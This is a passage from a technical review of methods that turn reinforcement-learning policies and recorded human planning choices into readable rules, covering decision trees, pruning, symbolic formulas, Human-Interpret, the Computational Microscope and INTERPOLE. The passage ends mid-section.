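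The full trees are meant for a computer to check, so Farooq and Iqbal translated them into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a system with random elements. With five drones, PRISM calculated a 0.3 percent chance of a collision, below the 1 percent limit, and 16 of 18 properties met their targets.

These results apply to a model built from the trees and are difficult to carry over to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound that adds the rate of disagreement between tree and network once for every step. With 2.1 percent disagreement over 200 steps, the bound on collision probability is 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. They therefore also ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes, and collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of them.

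### Cutting a tree down

A large tree may contain a much smaller one that performs nearly as well. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and remove branches, rerunning the policy to measure the effect on its reward. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes the least-visited nodes in batches. If the reward falls too far, it restores the batch and tries each half separately, because a policy may depend on a node it rarely visits.

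For LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they report these stages:

| Leaves | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, so pruning can help as well as hurt. Rewards varied widely between episodes, though, so small differences in the table mean little. In cart-pole, a tree could shrink from eight leaves to six without losing performance. But even before pruning, the tree earned only 56 percent of the network's reward in a simulated running task and 46 percent in a walking task.

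AI-Interpret also uses the score to decide how much to leave out, but it discards demonstrations before fitting the rule, whereas pruning removes branches after fitting the tree. With pruning, a reader can see which branch each cut removed by comparing the trees before and after it.

### Conditions that require arithmetic

Trees can also become large because each question tests only one input. If the right action depends on a combination of position and speed, such a tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each condition compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. The method is designed for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, so each rule ends in a formula for the action instead of a fixed choice. It fits a tree within a DAgger loop, merges neighbouring leaves that can share a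 formula, and simplifies the result into disjunctive normal form.

Their example is Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The method produces two rules, with x for position and v for velocity:

- If any of three inequalities holds, accelerate by 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, accelerate by 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The rules contain 16 conditions and coefficients in total, and they perform as well as the network. They are very compact, but it takes some work to see what driving strategy the formulas describe.

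Charts can be easier to read than formulas. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) distilled a network that adjusts a wind farm's output to help balance the Belgian grid. The distilled policy is an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from single inputs and pairs of inputs. An expert can examine each contribution separately as a curve or heat map.

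The full model has 15 charts. Bruninx and colleagues also built a version with seven, keeping only effects that an expert could justify. They also used what they call "value-oriented" distillation, which weights situations by how much more the network's policy actually earned than a simple price rule. VIPER instead weights states by how much is at stake in them.

The network reduced the wind farm's imbalance costs by 93 percent, the full model by 89 percent, and the seven-chart version by 82 percent. A decision tree three questions deep cut them by 77 percent, and a price rule of the kind common in industry by 54 percent. The weighting contributed little to the seven-chart version, which would still have cut costs by about 80 percent without it.

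One chart showed that the policy reduced output especially sharply when the estimated price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour. The researchers had expected stronger reactions to even lower prices, but then found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate fell in that range.

They also replaced an effect they couldn't justify. It could make the farm persist in the direction of its forecasting error regardless of what the grid needed. Replacing it makes sense for a controller that has to satisfy its operators. But when the purpose is to find out how a policy or a person decides, an effect that experts can't justify may be the most important one to report.

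### Writing the rule in one go

All these methods require a new fit or search for each policy. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write the formula directly. They generated about 450,000 random formulas of at most 30 symbols, calculated what each would do in random situations, and trained the transformer to reconstruct each formula from 64 examples of that formula's choices.

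They tested it on simulated animals that look for grass, each controlled by its own small network. The transformer produced a formula in 0.63 seconds, and on average its formulas were more accurate than those a genetic algorithm (a search modelled on evolution) found in 45 minutes. Training took 14.5 hours for a large initial network and another 13.5 hours for the smaller transformer derived from it, but this training is only needed once for each formula language.

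For one animal, the result was `argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age)`. The animal moves towards the most grass among the three directions, unless its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass values, in which case it moves down. The formula matched the network's choice in 509 of 512 random situations. It is easy to follow, but it doesn't explain why an old animal should move down. It could also be less accurate in the situations the animal actually encounters, since the test used random ones.

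### Rules about objects and time

Propositional rules test the present state. They can express "open end nodes until you find a 48" because the 48 remains visible once found. But a Mouselab belief state contains the revealed rewards, not the order in which they were revealed. A rule such as "never open two nodes on the same branch in a row" therefore needs an extra predicate for the previous click.

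Temporal logic has built-in operators for statements about time, such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until", and some versions also refer to the past. First-order logic adds "for every object" and "there is an object". Lequen (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, combined the two to describe planning programs. In one of the tasks, the planner makes sandwiches, puts them on trays and serves them to children. Lequen's method learned formulas that pick out one planner's behaviour from that of others, and he gives this one as a perfect description of a planner that serves each child as soon as a sandwich is ready:

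∀x ∈ Sandwich. ∃y ∈ Tray. notprepared(x) U ○on(x, y)

"U" means "until" and "○" means "in the next state". Under the formula, each sandwich remains unprepared until just before it is on a tray, so the planner never leaves a finished sandwich waiting to be put on one. The formula applies to any number of sandwiches and trays. To write it as a propositional rule, someone would have to handcraft predicates that capture both the comparison across sandwiches and the timing.

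A formula of this kind describes a whole plan and may not determine the next step. For example, "Every child will eventually be served" is true of every successful plan, so it is very little help in choosing what to do now.

These formulas are also hard to learn. Lequen proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of any known method that solves every case can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. The proof builds on a puzzle called set cover, which asks whether some k sets from a given collection together include every element. Lequen turns each element into a one-state example that lists the sets it belongs to, and allows the formula to refer to at most k sets. A formula that fits the examples then exists only if k sets are enough. Since each example has only one state, choosing which objects to refer to is enough to make the problem hard, even when nothing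 changes over time.

Lequen uses a solver to look for the formula with the best fit. On three training tasks for the sandwich planners, a complete search over formulas with two quantifiers ("for every" or "there is") and three logical operators took between three and four hours. With four operators, no search on three tasks finished within the nine-hour limit. The searches also returned hundreds of formulas, so a reader still has to decide which describes the planner best.

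Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, have a language model propose the rules instead of listing all the possibilities. The rules refer to features such as the number of misplaced blocks, and may require a move to reduce that number. A program then follows every move the rules allow and reports any endless loop or state where they offer no move, so that the language model can revise them. This produced working rules in 14 of 15 planning domains. In the other, the language for features couldn't express a distinction the rules needed. The rules are new solutions to the tasks, not imitations of an existing policy, and the proofs cover only the training tasks.

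### Explaining one run instead of the whole policy

If no short rule covers the whole policy, a reader can still ask why it made a particular series of decisions. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) describes a method that looks for a small set of facts about the starting situation that guarantees the same decisions whatever else is true. The method starts with all the facts and tries removing them one at a time. If a solver finds that the decisions could change without a fact, the method puts that fact back.

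In one example, a traveller needs to use a toll road and has neither cash nor a pass. The policy is to drive to a cash machine and withdraw money if it is sunny, and to buy an expensive pass online if it isn't. An explanation of the trip on a sunny day has to mention the weather, so the reader can see that the policy uses an odd criterion. The explanation describes the policy exactly, but only for situations that share the facts it lists.

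### Reading a rule and using it

The table compares what a person or a computer could do with each form. Its judgements about unaided use are estimates based on the number of steps and the arithmetic involved.

| Form | What a condition may contain | Size in the examples | Could a person apply it unaided? | Can a computer verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short propositional rule (AI-Interpret) | Handmade yes-or-no predicates | Up to 5 predicates per "and" group | Yes, if the predicates are simple | Yes, in a small finite task |
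| Decision tree | One input and a threshold | 6 leaves to about 4,200 internal nodes | From memory if small; otherwise one decision at a time | Yes; Bastani and colleagues proved properties of theirs |
| Random forest | The same, combined across many trees | 190,628 nodes | No | Harder; Dmitruka and Freivalds didn't try |
| Program (PIRL) | Arithmetic on recent sensor readings | One "if" and two formulas | No, the arithmetic is too fast | Yes; Verma and colleagues checked several properties |
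| Rules with weighted sums (ORCAID) | Linear inequalities | 2 rules, size 16, for Mountain Car | Only with a calculator | Planned |
| Additive charts | Curves and heat maps of one or two inputs | 7 or 15 charts | Slowly, by adding up values from the charts | Not tried |
| Formula from a transformer | Arithmetic and comparisons of inputs | At most 30 symbols | Sometimes | Not tried |
| First-order temporal formula | Objects, quantifiers and the order of events | 2–4 operators, 1–2 quantifiers | To check a finished plan, yes; to choose a step, often not | Yes, against any recorded plan |
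| Rules about numbers and relations of objects | Counts, distances and how a move changes them | Varies by domain | With effort | Yes, on given tasks |

Size is a poor guide to how readable a rule is. The accelerator program is shorter than the power-grid tree, but no one could do its calculations while driving, whereas an operator could work through the tree's questions on paper. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to understand than a smaller one if its questions mean something to the reader.

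There is also little evidence from human readers. Ringer and Tokic counted tree leaves and left user studies to future work. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate their rules on 15 questions about interpretability, but haven't yet compared the ratings with human judgements. Wang and colleagues argue that even a tree with five questions is harder to take in than one of their formulas, but they give only one example and didn't test the claim on people.

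## How are people's recorded planning choices turned into rules?

AI-Interpret needs a policy that it can run again and again to produce demonstrations. With people, researchers have only a log of clicks from many participants, who plan in different ways and sometimes slip. Skirzyński and colleagues built Human-Interpret for this case. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record people's clicks in Mouselab-MDP, together with what they knew at each click and when they stopped.
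2. Sort the click sequences into K groups and fit a policy to each group.
3. Keep only the most probable actions of each fitted policy, and run it to generate demonstrations.
4. Run a modified AI-Interpret on each group's demonstrations to get a formula in disjunctive normal form.
5. Rewrite the formula as a procedure with "until" and "unless", prune it, and translate it into English.
6. Do this for different values of K and choose among them with a statistical criterion.
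7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 ten times, and keep the strategies that turn up in at least seven of the ten runs.

The clicks came from an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which 180 people each played 30 rounds with increasing variance, 20 for training and 10 as a test. One group received no feedback, another received feedback on their first move, and a third received feedback on every click, which was meant to teach them the optimal strategy. The data therefore mix people's own ways of planning with a strategy that some of them were being taught.

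### Fitting policies to the clicks

Each fitted policy is a softmax policy, which gives every available action a with features f(s, a) the probability

π(a | s) = exp(w · f(s, a)) / Σ exp(w · f(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, including stopping. w is a list of weights, one for each of 19 features. Some features describe where a node is, such as its depth or whether it is an end node. Others describe what the player has seen, such as whether the last click revealed the highest possible reward. One feature is 0 for stopping and −1 for every click, so a higher weight on it makes stopping more likely relative to clicking.

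Suppose a group has a weight of 3 on "is an end node", a weight of 1 on the reluctance feature, and 0 on everything else. At the start of a round, the exponential is e² ≈ 7.4 for each end node, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for each other node, and 1 for stopping. Dividing by the total of about 47.5 gives each end node a probability of 15.5 percent, each other node 0.8 percent, and stopping 2.1 percent.

Because nobody knows in advance which strategy produced each click sequence, Human-Interpret groups the sequences with expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two steps. It uses the current weights to estimate how likely each sequence is to belong to each group, then adjusts each group's weights to make its sequences more probable. It stops when the improvement becomes tiny. The method groups each round separately, so one participant's rounds can end up in several groups.

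Human-Interpret next removes the noise from the policy. In each belief state, it keeps only the actions with the highest probability and chooses among them at random. In the example, the simplified policy would open one of the six end nodes, each with a probability of 1/6. Human-Interpret then plays 128 rounds with this policy to get its demonstrations. Unlike a raw log of clicks, the policy also shows which actions tie for best.

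The simplification can also distort a policy, because it compares single actions. Suppose the fitted policy stops with a probability of 15 percent and clicks each of the six end nodes with a probability of 14 percent. It then clicks about 85 percent of the time, but the simplified policy always stops.

### Why the return ratio no longer works

AI-Interpret requires a rule to achieve at least a set fraction of the policy's return. This test suits an optimal policy, because no rule can achieve a higher return. But if the policy imitates imperfect planners, a rule can pass by producing much better planning than theirs.

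The return ratio is meaningless when scores are zero or negative. In some runs, Human-Interpret found a strategy that opens the three first-step nodes and nothing else. With increasing variance, the best of the three is worth 2.625 points on average and the clicks subtract 3, so the strategy scores −0.375. A much worse rule that scores −3 would have a return ratio of 8 and pass easily. For someone who never clicks, the expected score is 0, so the ratio is undefined.

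Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the ratio with a measure they call divergence:

div(ψ) = (J(π_ψ) − J(π)) / J(π*)

As before, J is the expected score, π_ψ is the policy that follows rule ψ, and π is the policy the rule should describe. π* is the optimal policy for the task. Its score is always positive here, so the difference in scores can be expressed as a fraction of it. The benchmark allowed a divergence of up to 0.2, and the optimal policy scores 39.97, so a rule could score up to about 8 points more than the fitted policy. The printed formula has no absolute value, so taken literally it would also accept any rule that scores worse, however bad. The paper's list of parameters calls the limit a maximum "difference", which suggests that it is meant to apply in both directions.

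An eight-point allowance is generous. "Open the three first-step nodes" and "never click" differ by less than half a point, so researchers can distinguish them only by using the demonstrations. The measure also requires researchers to solve the task or approximate the optimal score, even when they only want to describe what people do.

### From a formula to a procedure

AI-Interpret's formulas are easy to draw as flowcharts, but the reader has to think of a click before using the flowchart to check whether it is allowed. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, tested whether step-by-step instructions are easier to follow. They asked 42 people to click nodes according to either a flowchart or a two-sentence procedure for the same strategy. Colours represented the nodes' properties, and the researchers didn't mention rewards,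 so participants had no reason to plan in their own way.

With the procedure, an average of 85.2 percent of people's clicks agreed with the strategy, compared with 68.8 percent with the flowchart. People were also faster with the procedure, taking 21.0 seconds instead of 31.6. The researchers wrote the procedure by hand, so the experiment supports the format but doesn't test automatic conversion. It measured how well people follow a rule, which isn't quite the same as how well a researcher understands a strategy by reading it.

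Becker and colleagues then wrote an algorithm, DNF2LTL, that does the conversion. LTL stands for linear temporal logic. Human-Interpret uses this algorithm for step 5. The familiar three-predicate rule shows how it works:

`not is_observed AND is_leaf AND not is_max_observed`

The algorithm first removes predicates that describe the general state of play instead of the candidate node, because these work better as conditions for ending a step. Here it removes `not is_max_observed`, which leaves "open hidden end nodes" with no instruction to stop.

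It then looks for an "until" condition, one that is false at every click and true when the player moves on or stops. In the earlier example round, the player found −24, +24 and +48 and then stopped. Four possible conditions would have these values:

| Possible "until" condition | Before click 1 | Before click 2 | Before click 3 | At the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last click revealed a 48 | no | no | no | yes |
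| A positive reward is visible | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least three nodes are open | no | no | no | yes |
| All end nodes are open | no | no | no | no |

"A positive reward is visible" fails because the player made another click after finding the +24. "At least three nodes are open" fits this round as well as "the last click revealed a 48", but it will fail in a round where the 48 turns up on the first or fifth click. If several conditions fit, the algorithm takes the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The result is:

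`not is_observed AND is_leaf UNTIL is_max_observed`

In some rounds there is no 48, and the player stops after opening all six end nodes. No single condition in the table is false before every click and true when the player stops in both kinds of round. The algorithm therefore also tries pairs of conditions joined by "or", and "all end nodes are open or the last click revealed a 48" covers both kinds.

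The last step translates the formula into sentences, using a dictionary that has a phrase for each predicate and a template for each temporal operator. The two node predicates become "they are unobserved leaves", which appears under an opening instruction to click on nodes that satisfy the listed conditions. The "until" part becomes "Repeat this step until the previously observed node uncovers a 48." Changing the dictionary adapts the same formula to another task. In a trip-planning version, the end nodes become the most distant hotels and the rewards become prices.

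Formulas with several groups of predicates also need an order. DNF2LTL goes through the demonstrations, notes which group is true at each click, and records which group follows which. Suppose one group describes opening an end node on a new branch, and another describes opening its twin. In the demonstrations the two alternate, so the algorithm builds a loop. Some rounds end halfway through a pair, because the first of the two nodes held a 48, so it adds an "unless". The procedure then reads:

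1. Open a hidden end node.
2. Unless it revealed a 48, open its twin.
3. Go back to step 1, unless all end nodes are open or the last click revealed a 48.

If the algorithm can't find a suitable "until" condition, it uses "repeat this step as long as possible" instead. A reader therefore can't tell from the wording whether people continued as long as possible or the algorithm failed to find the condition that made them stop.

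Pruning removes predicates one at a time if doing so makes people's clicks more probable under the description. Removing a predicate raises this likelihood by allowing clicks that the predicate had ruled out, but lowers it by making the rule less specific. When the demonstrations suggest several possible procedures, the algorithm prunes each of them and keeps the one with the highest likelihood, so less common orders of doing things can be lost.

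### Choosing how many strategies there are

All of this assumes a fixed number of groups. Skirzyński and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 20 and compared the resulting sets of descriptions. For a click sequence τ, a set of K descriptions gives the probability

P(τ) = (1/K) Σᵢ Πⱼ [ (1 − εᵢ) πᵢ(aⱼ | sⱼ) + εᵢ π̄ᵢ(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here πᵢ chooses at random among the actions that description i allows, π̄ᵢ chooses at random among those it forbids, and εᵢ is the error rate for that group. Without the error term, one stray click would give the whole sequence a probability of zero, which is the problem LPP had with the noisy games of Nim.

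Adding groups nearly always improves the fit to the data, so choosing how many to use requires a penalty for complexity. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a model scores better the more probable it makes the recorded clicks, and worse for each parameter estimated. The researchers also rejected a candidate number of groups if AI-Interpret left even one group without a description, because they considered such a group useless for understanding people. This rule also favours groupings that happen to suit the vocabulary.

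The results still vary from run to run, so the method repeats the process ten times and takes a vote. To choose the threshold of seven, Skirzyński and colleagues ran the process 21 times and looked at the roughly 300,000 ways of picking ten of those runs. They chose the threshold that worked best on 70 percent of these subsets and tested it on the rest, where the method returned its typical result about 80 percent of the time. When two results differed, the difference was 1.45 strategies on average.

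These figures are less reliable than they look because all the subsets come from the same 21 runs. Two subsets of ten share almost five runs on average, so the test subsets contain little new data. The small standard errors in the paper don't measure how well the method would work with other participants. The threshold also came from comparing the output with strategies that people had already found by hand, and a researcher starting on a new task wouldn't have such a list.

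### What did it find?

Jain and colleagues had compiled the list by going through the same clicks by hand, identifying 79 strategies. In its median run, Human-Interpret returned five strategies, four of which had counterparts on the manual list.

| Strategy | Share according to Human-Interpret | Share according to the manual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Open end nodes until a 48 appears (Strategy 4) | 16.7% | 36.6% |
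| The same, but finishing each pair of twins first (Strategy 1) | 31.0% | 0.36% |
| Don't click (Strategy 2) | 22.6% | 13.2% |
| Click at random or stop (Strategy 21) | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Open all end nodes in pairs (Strategy 6) | 6.3% | no counterpart |

According to the manual analysis, the four genuine strategies cover 51 percent of people's planning operations. Nearly all of that comes from two of them, "open end nodes until a 48 appears" and "don't click". These are two of the three most common strategies on the manual list, so the method found much of what matters most. Both are also so simple that a researcher would probably notice them within an hour of looking at the data.

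The two analyses differ most on Strategy 1. Skirzyński and colleagues argue that the manual analysis was wrong here. Strategy 1 is a special case of Strategy 4, and the clicks grouped under Strategy 1 fit it considerably better than they fit the strategies the manual analysis had assigned to them. If that is right, Human-Interpret found a regularity that people had missed. Its meaning is less clear, because twins are usually close together on the screen. Someone who just moves the mouse to the nearest hidden end node would produce much the same clicks as someone who deliberately finishes one branch before starting another.

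Human-Interpret may have overestimated "don't click", the description that matched its model but not people's clicks. The researchers attribute this to the grouping. Keeping only the most probable action could also have contributed, since it can turn a group that usually clicks into one that never does.

Precision was 0.8 and recall 0.4. Precision is the share of returned strategies that are genuine, here four of five. Recall is the share of genuine strategies that the method returns, but the paper counts only those that turned up in at least one of the 21 runs. There were 10, so recall is four out of 10. Measured against all 79 strategies, it would be about 5 percent. (The two labels are the wrong way round in the results table of the preprint by Skirzyński and colleagues, but correct in the published version.)

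The automatic analysis took 20 days, compared with 120 for the manual one. Studying the problem and preparing the vocabulary took about two weeks, computing took five days, and looking at the results took one. But the automatic analysis found far fewer strategies, so it took five days per genuine strategy, compared with about a day and a half for the manual one. Skirzyński and colleagues estimate that searching for up to 80 groups would take roughly 20 days of computing, about four times as much. That would still be much faster than working by hand if the additional groups turned out to be describable.

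### A missing predicate

The third most common strategy on the manual list, which accounts for about 6 percent of rounds, never appeared in the output. People who use it open end nodes in random order and stop once they have found two 24s in a row. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute its absence to the vocabulary, which has predicates for the highest reward but none for the second-highest.

Adding a predicate for "the last click revealed a 24" probably wouldn't be enough, because the strategy depends on the last two clicks and the vocabulary's predicates about order cover only the last one. None of the 19 features used to fit the policies records two 24s in a row either, so a fitted policy could hardly reproduce this way of stopping, even if the vocabulary could describe it.

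No run found the strategy, so it doesn't lower the recall of 0.4. Recall therefore leaves out exactly the strategies that the vocabulary can't express.

Skirzyński and colleagues propose a version of Human-Interpret in which a researcher would help improve the descriptions. The software would flag rounds whose clicks are hardly more probable under the assigned description than under random clicking. The researcher would examine these rounds, work out which predicates are missing, add them and run the program again, repeating the process until the share of flagged rounds stops falling. This would reveal gaps in the vocabulary, but someone would still have to recognise the pattern in the flagged rounds.

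### A missing stopping condition

Strategy 6 is the only result with no match on the manual list. The player opens an end node, then its twin, and continues like this as long as possible. A very similar strategy on the manual list allows the player to stop early. Skirzyński and colleagues think the stopping condition disappeared when AI-Interpret discarded demonstrations it couldn't describe simply. Across all groups, AI-Interpret used only 67 percent of the demonstrations.

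They conclude that the vocabulary must have been unable to describe the discarded ones. But the vocabulary does have a condition for stopping at a 48, since Strategy 1 uses it. So the people in this group may have stopped for some other reason, or for several reasons that the grouping mixed together.

Two of the method's safeguards failed to catch this error. The vote across runs removes errors that occur by chance, but this one recurred because each run used the same vocabulary and discarded data in the same way. The divergence test is too lenient to catch it. Someone who opens end nodes until a 48 appears scores about 39.7 points on average, and someone who always opens all six scores about 37.0. That is a divergence of 0.07, well below the limit of 0.2. Forgetting to stop adds only a few clicks, so it barely changes the scores the test compares, even though when to stop is one of the main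 things a planner has to decide.

When AI-Interpret drops a demonstration, the corresponding human clicks remain in the group and still count towards the strategy's reported share. The 6.3 percent for Strategy 6 therefore includes clicks that its description does not account for.

### Letting a language model write the description

More recent methods avoid a fixed list of predicates by having a language model write a program. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes how the model proposes code, often in Python, which researchers run and fit to data from people or animals. A general programming language can easily express "the last two clicks both revealed a 24", so researchers don't have to list that condition in advance.

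Some evidence suggests that programs written by a language model can match those written by people. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 to write programs for strategies that pairs of participants had developed together. Two trained annotators had also written programs for ten of the pairs. The annotators' programs had an average consistency with the recorded behaviour of 0.35 in the first block of the experiment and 0.56 in the second, while the model's best-fitting programs reached 0.40 and 0.68. The comparison favours the model, though, because its prompts contained the annotators' programs for the same pairs, and because the researchers picked its best program for each block but averaged over the annotators.

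Free-form code can also fit the data in ways that make no psychological sense. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds two checks to the search. One rejects models with an invalid structure, and the other removes redundant parameters, much as Human-Interpret prunes predicates. On three behavioural tasks, the resulting models performed about as well as models designed for each task. Without the structural checks, the search tended to produce models that violated known constraints on behaviour.

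## Can a rule be obtained for one particular person?

Human-Interpret describes groups of rounds pooled from many people. A teacher or coach would want to know how one particular person plans, and the planning experiment recorded little about each participant. Everyone played 30 rounds. Someone who opens end nodes until a 48 appears makes 3.3 clicks per round on average, so their whole record contains about 100 clicks and 30 decisions to stop. (Jain and colleagues count 164 participants in this experiment, not the 180 that Skirzyński and colleagues report, and give 10 training and 20 test rounds instead of 20 and 10.)

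Most of those clicks don't help distinguish similar strategies. Suppose two players both open end nodes until they find a 48, but one also stops after two 24s in a row. They behave differently only if two 24s in a row appear before any 48, while some end node is still hidden. That happens in about 13 percent of rounds, or four out of 30. Jain and colleagues found that people who used this strategy at all used it in about a third of their rounds, so a typical user would reveal the habit only once or twice in 30 rounds.

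People also change how they plan. The participants were practising, and some were receiving feedback meant to change their strategy. Even the most common strategy, opening end nodes until a 48 appears, accounted for only 63 percent of the rounds played by people who used it at least once. A policy fitted to all 30 of a person's rounds would blend several strategies, but a short stretch of rounds would contain too few clicks to fit a policy.

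To get a rule for one person, some researchers match the person to a list of known strategies, which takes much less data than building a new rule. Others fit a simple, readable model directly to the person's recorded decisions.

### Matching each round to a known strategy

Jain and colleagues call their matching method the Computational Microscope. It uses a list of 79 strategies that they compiled by hand, adding a new strategy whenever a round fitted none of those already listed. If they saw no pattern in a round's clicks, they counted it as random clicking. They then turned each strategy into a softmax policy with 51 features and set its weights using simulated clicks. Because the weights are already set, a new person's data are needed only to infer which strategy the person used in each round and how noisily they followed it.

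The method uses Bayes' theorem to choose between strategies, as LPP does to choose between rules. It multiplies each strategy's prior probability by the probability of the round's clicks under that strategy. Suppose there are only two candidates, and both open end nodes until a 48 appears. The "any end" strategy picks at random among the hidden end nodes. The "twins" strategy opens a node's twin before moving to another branch, but one time in ten it opens one of the four other end nodes by mistake.

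In round 1, the person finds −24, opens its twin and finds +24, then finds a 48 on another branch and stops. The probability of these clicks is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/120 under "any end" and 1/6 × 9/10 × 1/4 = 4.5/120 under "twins". If both strategies were equally probable beforehand, "twins" now has a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82 percent.

In round 2, the person finds −48, goes straight to another branch, finds a 48 and stops. The probability of this is 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30 under "any end" and 1/6 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/240 under "twins", so round 2 favours "any end" by 8 to 1.

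The Computational Microscope considers the rounds together. It assumes that a person keeps the same strategy from one round to the next with probability p_stay, and otherwise jumps to any of the other 78 with equal probability:

P(next = s | current) = p_stay if s is the current strategy, and (1 − p_stay) / 78 otherwise

The example has only two strategies and four possible histories, with p_stay set to 0.9. The table gives the probability of the clicks relative to the first row.

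| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability beforehand | Relative probability of the clicks | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any end | any end | 0.45 | 1 | 48% |
| twins | twins | 0.45 | 0.56 | 27% |
| twins | any end | 0.05 | 4.5 | 24% |
| any end | twins | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1% |

The method reports the most probable history, which is "any end" in both rounds, even though round 1 on its own pointed to "twins". The two histories that begin with "twins" add up to 51 percent, so the reported label for round 1 is about as likely to be wrong as right. A reader who sees only the reported history wouldn't know that. With 79 strategies and 30 rounds, there are about 10⁵⁷ possible histories, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable one without listing them all.

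Jain and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated participants. It identified the right strategy in 80 percent of rounds and the right type of strategy, out of 13 types, in 92 percent. This shows that the method can tell the listed strategies apart, but the simulated participants used only those strategies, so the test can't establish whether the list covers what a new person does.

For real people the true strategy is unknown, so the researchers looked at how probable each click was under the best-matching strategy. With increasing variance, the average probability was 0.38, compared with 0.10 for random clicking. Even following a strategy perfectly can produce a similar average. In round 1 above, someone who followed "any end" perfectly would make choices with probabilities of 1/6, 1/5, 1/4 and 1, which average 0.40.

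### How individuals changed

The method showed that feedback had large effects. People who received feedback on every click used the near-optimal strategy in 58 percent of rounds, compared with 31 percent for people without feedback. Feedback on the first move seems to have done harm, since that group used the strategy in only 24 percent of rounds.

People also tended to jump between strategies instead of adjusting them gradually. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between how similar two strategies are and how often people switched between them, so the formula above treats all jumps as equally probable.

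In the study, 86 percent of people's learning paths were unique. Some of that variety is probably measurement error. If the method mislabels one round in five, as it did in the simulations, a person's record contains about six wrong labels, and two people who learned the same way could easily appear to have taken different paths. The paths look more alike when described using the 13 types. Without feedback, 6 percent of people began by looking only at the first step, then explored around nodes they had already opened, and finally looked for the best end node. With feedback on every click, 22 percent looked for the best end node from the start and never changed.

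A person's result is a series of labels, each with a readable description. This is a rule for one person only in a limited sense, because the method can only assign rules already on its list. Someone who uses a strategy that isn't on the list gets the nearest label or "random". A new task would need a new list, and the method assumes that people never change strategy within a round.

Data from the whole group can also help make up for the lack of data on each person. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lee and Gluck that estimates which strategies people in the group tend to start with and how they switch, then uses these estimates to constrain its conclusions about each individual. That method was developed for choices between options with several attributes and distinguishes four strategies, compared with 79 for the Computational Microscope.

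### Beliefs that may be wrong

The models that fit a readable form directly to decisions come mostly from medicine, where the decision-maker can't see the state that matters. A doctor deciding whether to order a brain scan doesn't know whether the patient is developing dementia and has to form a belief from earlier results. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, introduced INTERPOLE, which estimates both how the decision-maker updates beliefs and which beliefs lead to which actions. The belief update is

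bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Σₛ bₜ(s) T(s′ | s, aₜ) O(zₜ | aₜ, s′)

Here bₜ(s) is the probability the doctor assigns to state s at time t. T is how likely the doctor thinks the patient is to move from state s to state s′ after action aₜ, and O is how likely the doctor thinks result zₜ is in the new state. T and O reflect the doctor's beliefs about the disease and the tests, and these beliefs may be wrong.

The choice of action follows from the belief:

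π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

The sum runs over all actions a′. Each action a has a point μₐ in the space of beliefs, and the closer the current belief is to that point, the more probable the action. The boundary between two actions is the straight line halfway between their points, and η sets how sharply behaviour changes there. With three states (normal, mild impairment and dementia), all possible beliefs fit inside a triangle, so a reader can see the whole policy as regions of that triangle. Most of the clinicians Hüyük and colleagues surveyed preferred this form to a reward function.

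Allowing for wrong beliefs can greatly change the explanation of a person's decisions. Suppose a doctor starts out thinking a patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill, and declares the patient healthy after two negative tests. Healthy patients test negative 90 percent of the time. The test misses 60 percent of ill patients, but the doctor thinks it misses only 30 percent. Each negative result therefore multiplies the doctor's odds of "healthy" by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and two results give odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent confidence. An analyst who assumes the doctor knows the true error rate would multiply by 1.5 each time, get 69 percent, and conclude that the doctor is willing to act with much less confidence.

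A mistaken belief or a low threshold could explain why a doctor stops after two negatives, but they lead to different behavior when the results are mixed. After one positive result, the doctor with the mistaken belief needs four negatives to reach a threshold of 90 percent, whereas a well-informed doctor needs six to reach a threshold of 69 percent. Without records of such cases, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

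Hüyük and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simulated doctor who underestimated how often a test misses the disease. INTERPOLE recovered the doctor's true threshold of about 90 percent. A method that first estimated the test's real error rates put the threshold at about 70 percent, although it predicted much the same behaviour.

### Trees and weights that change with the patient

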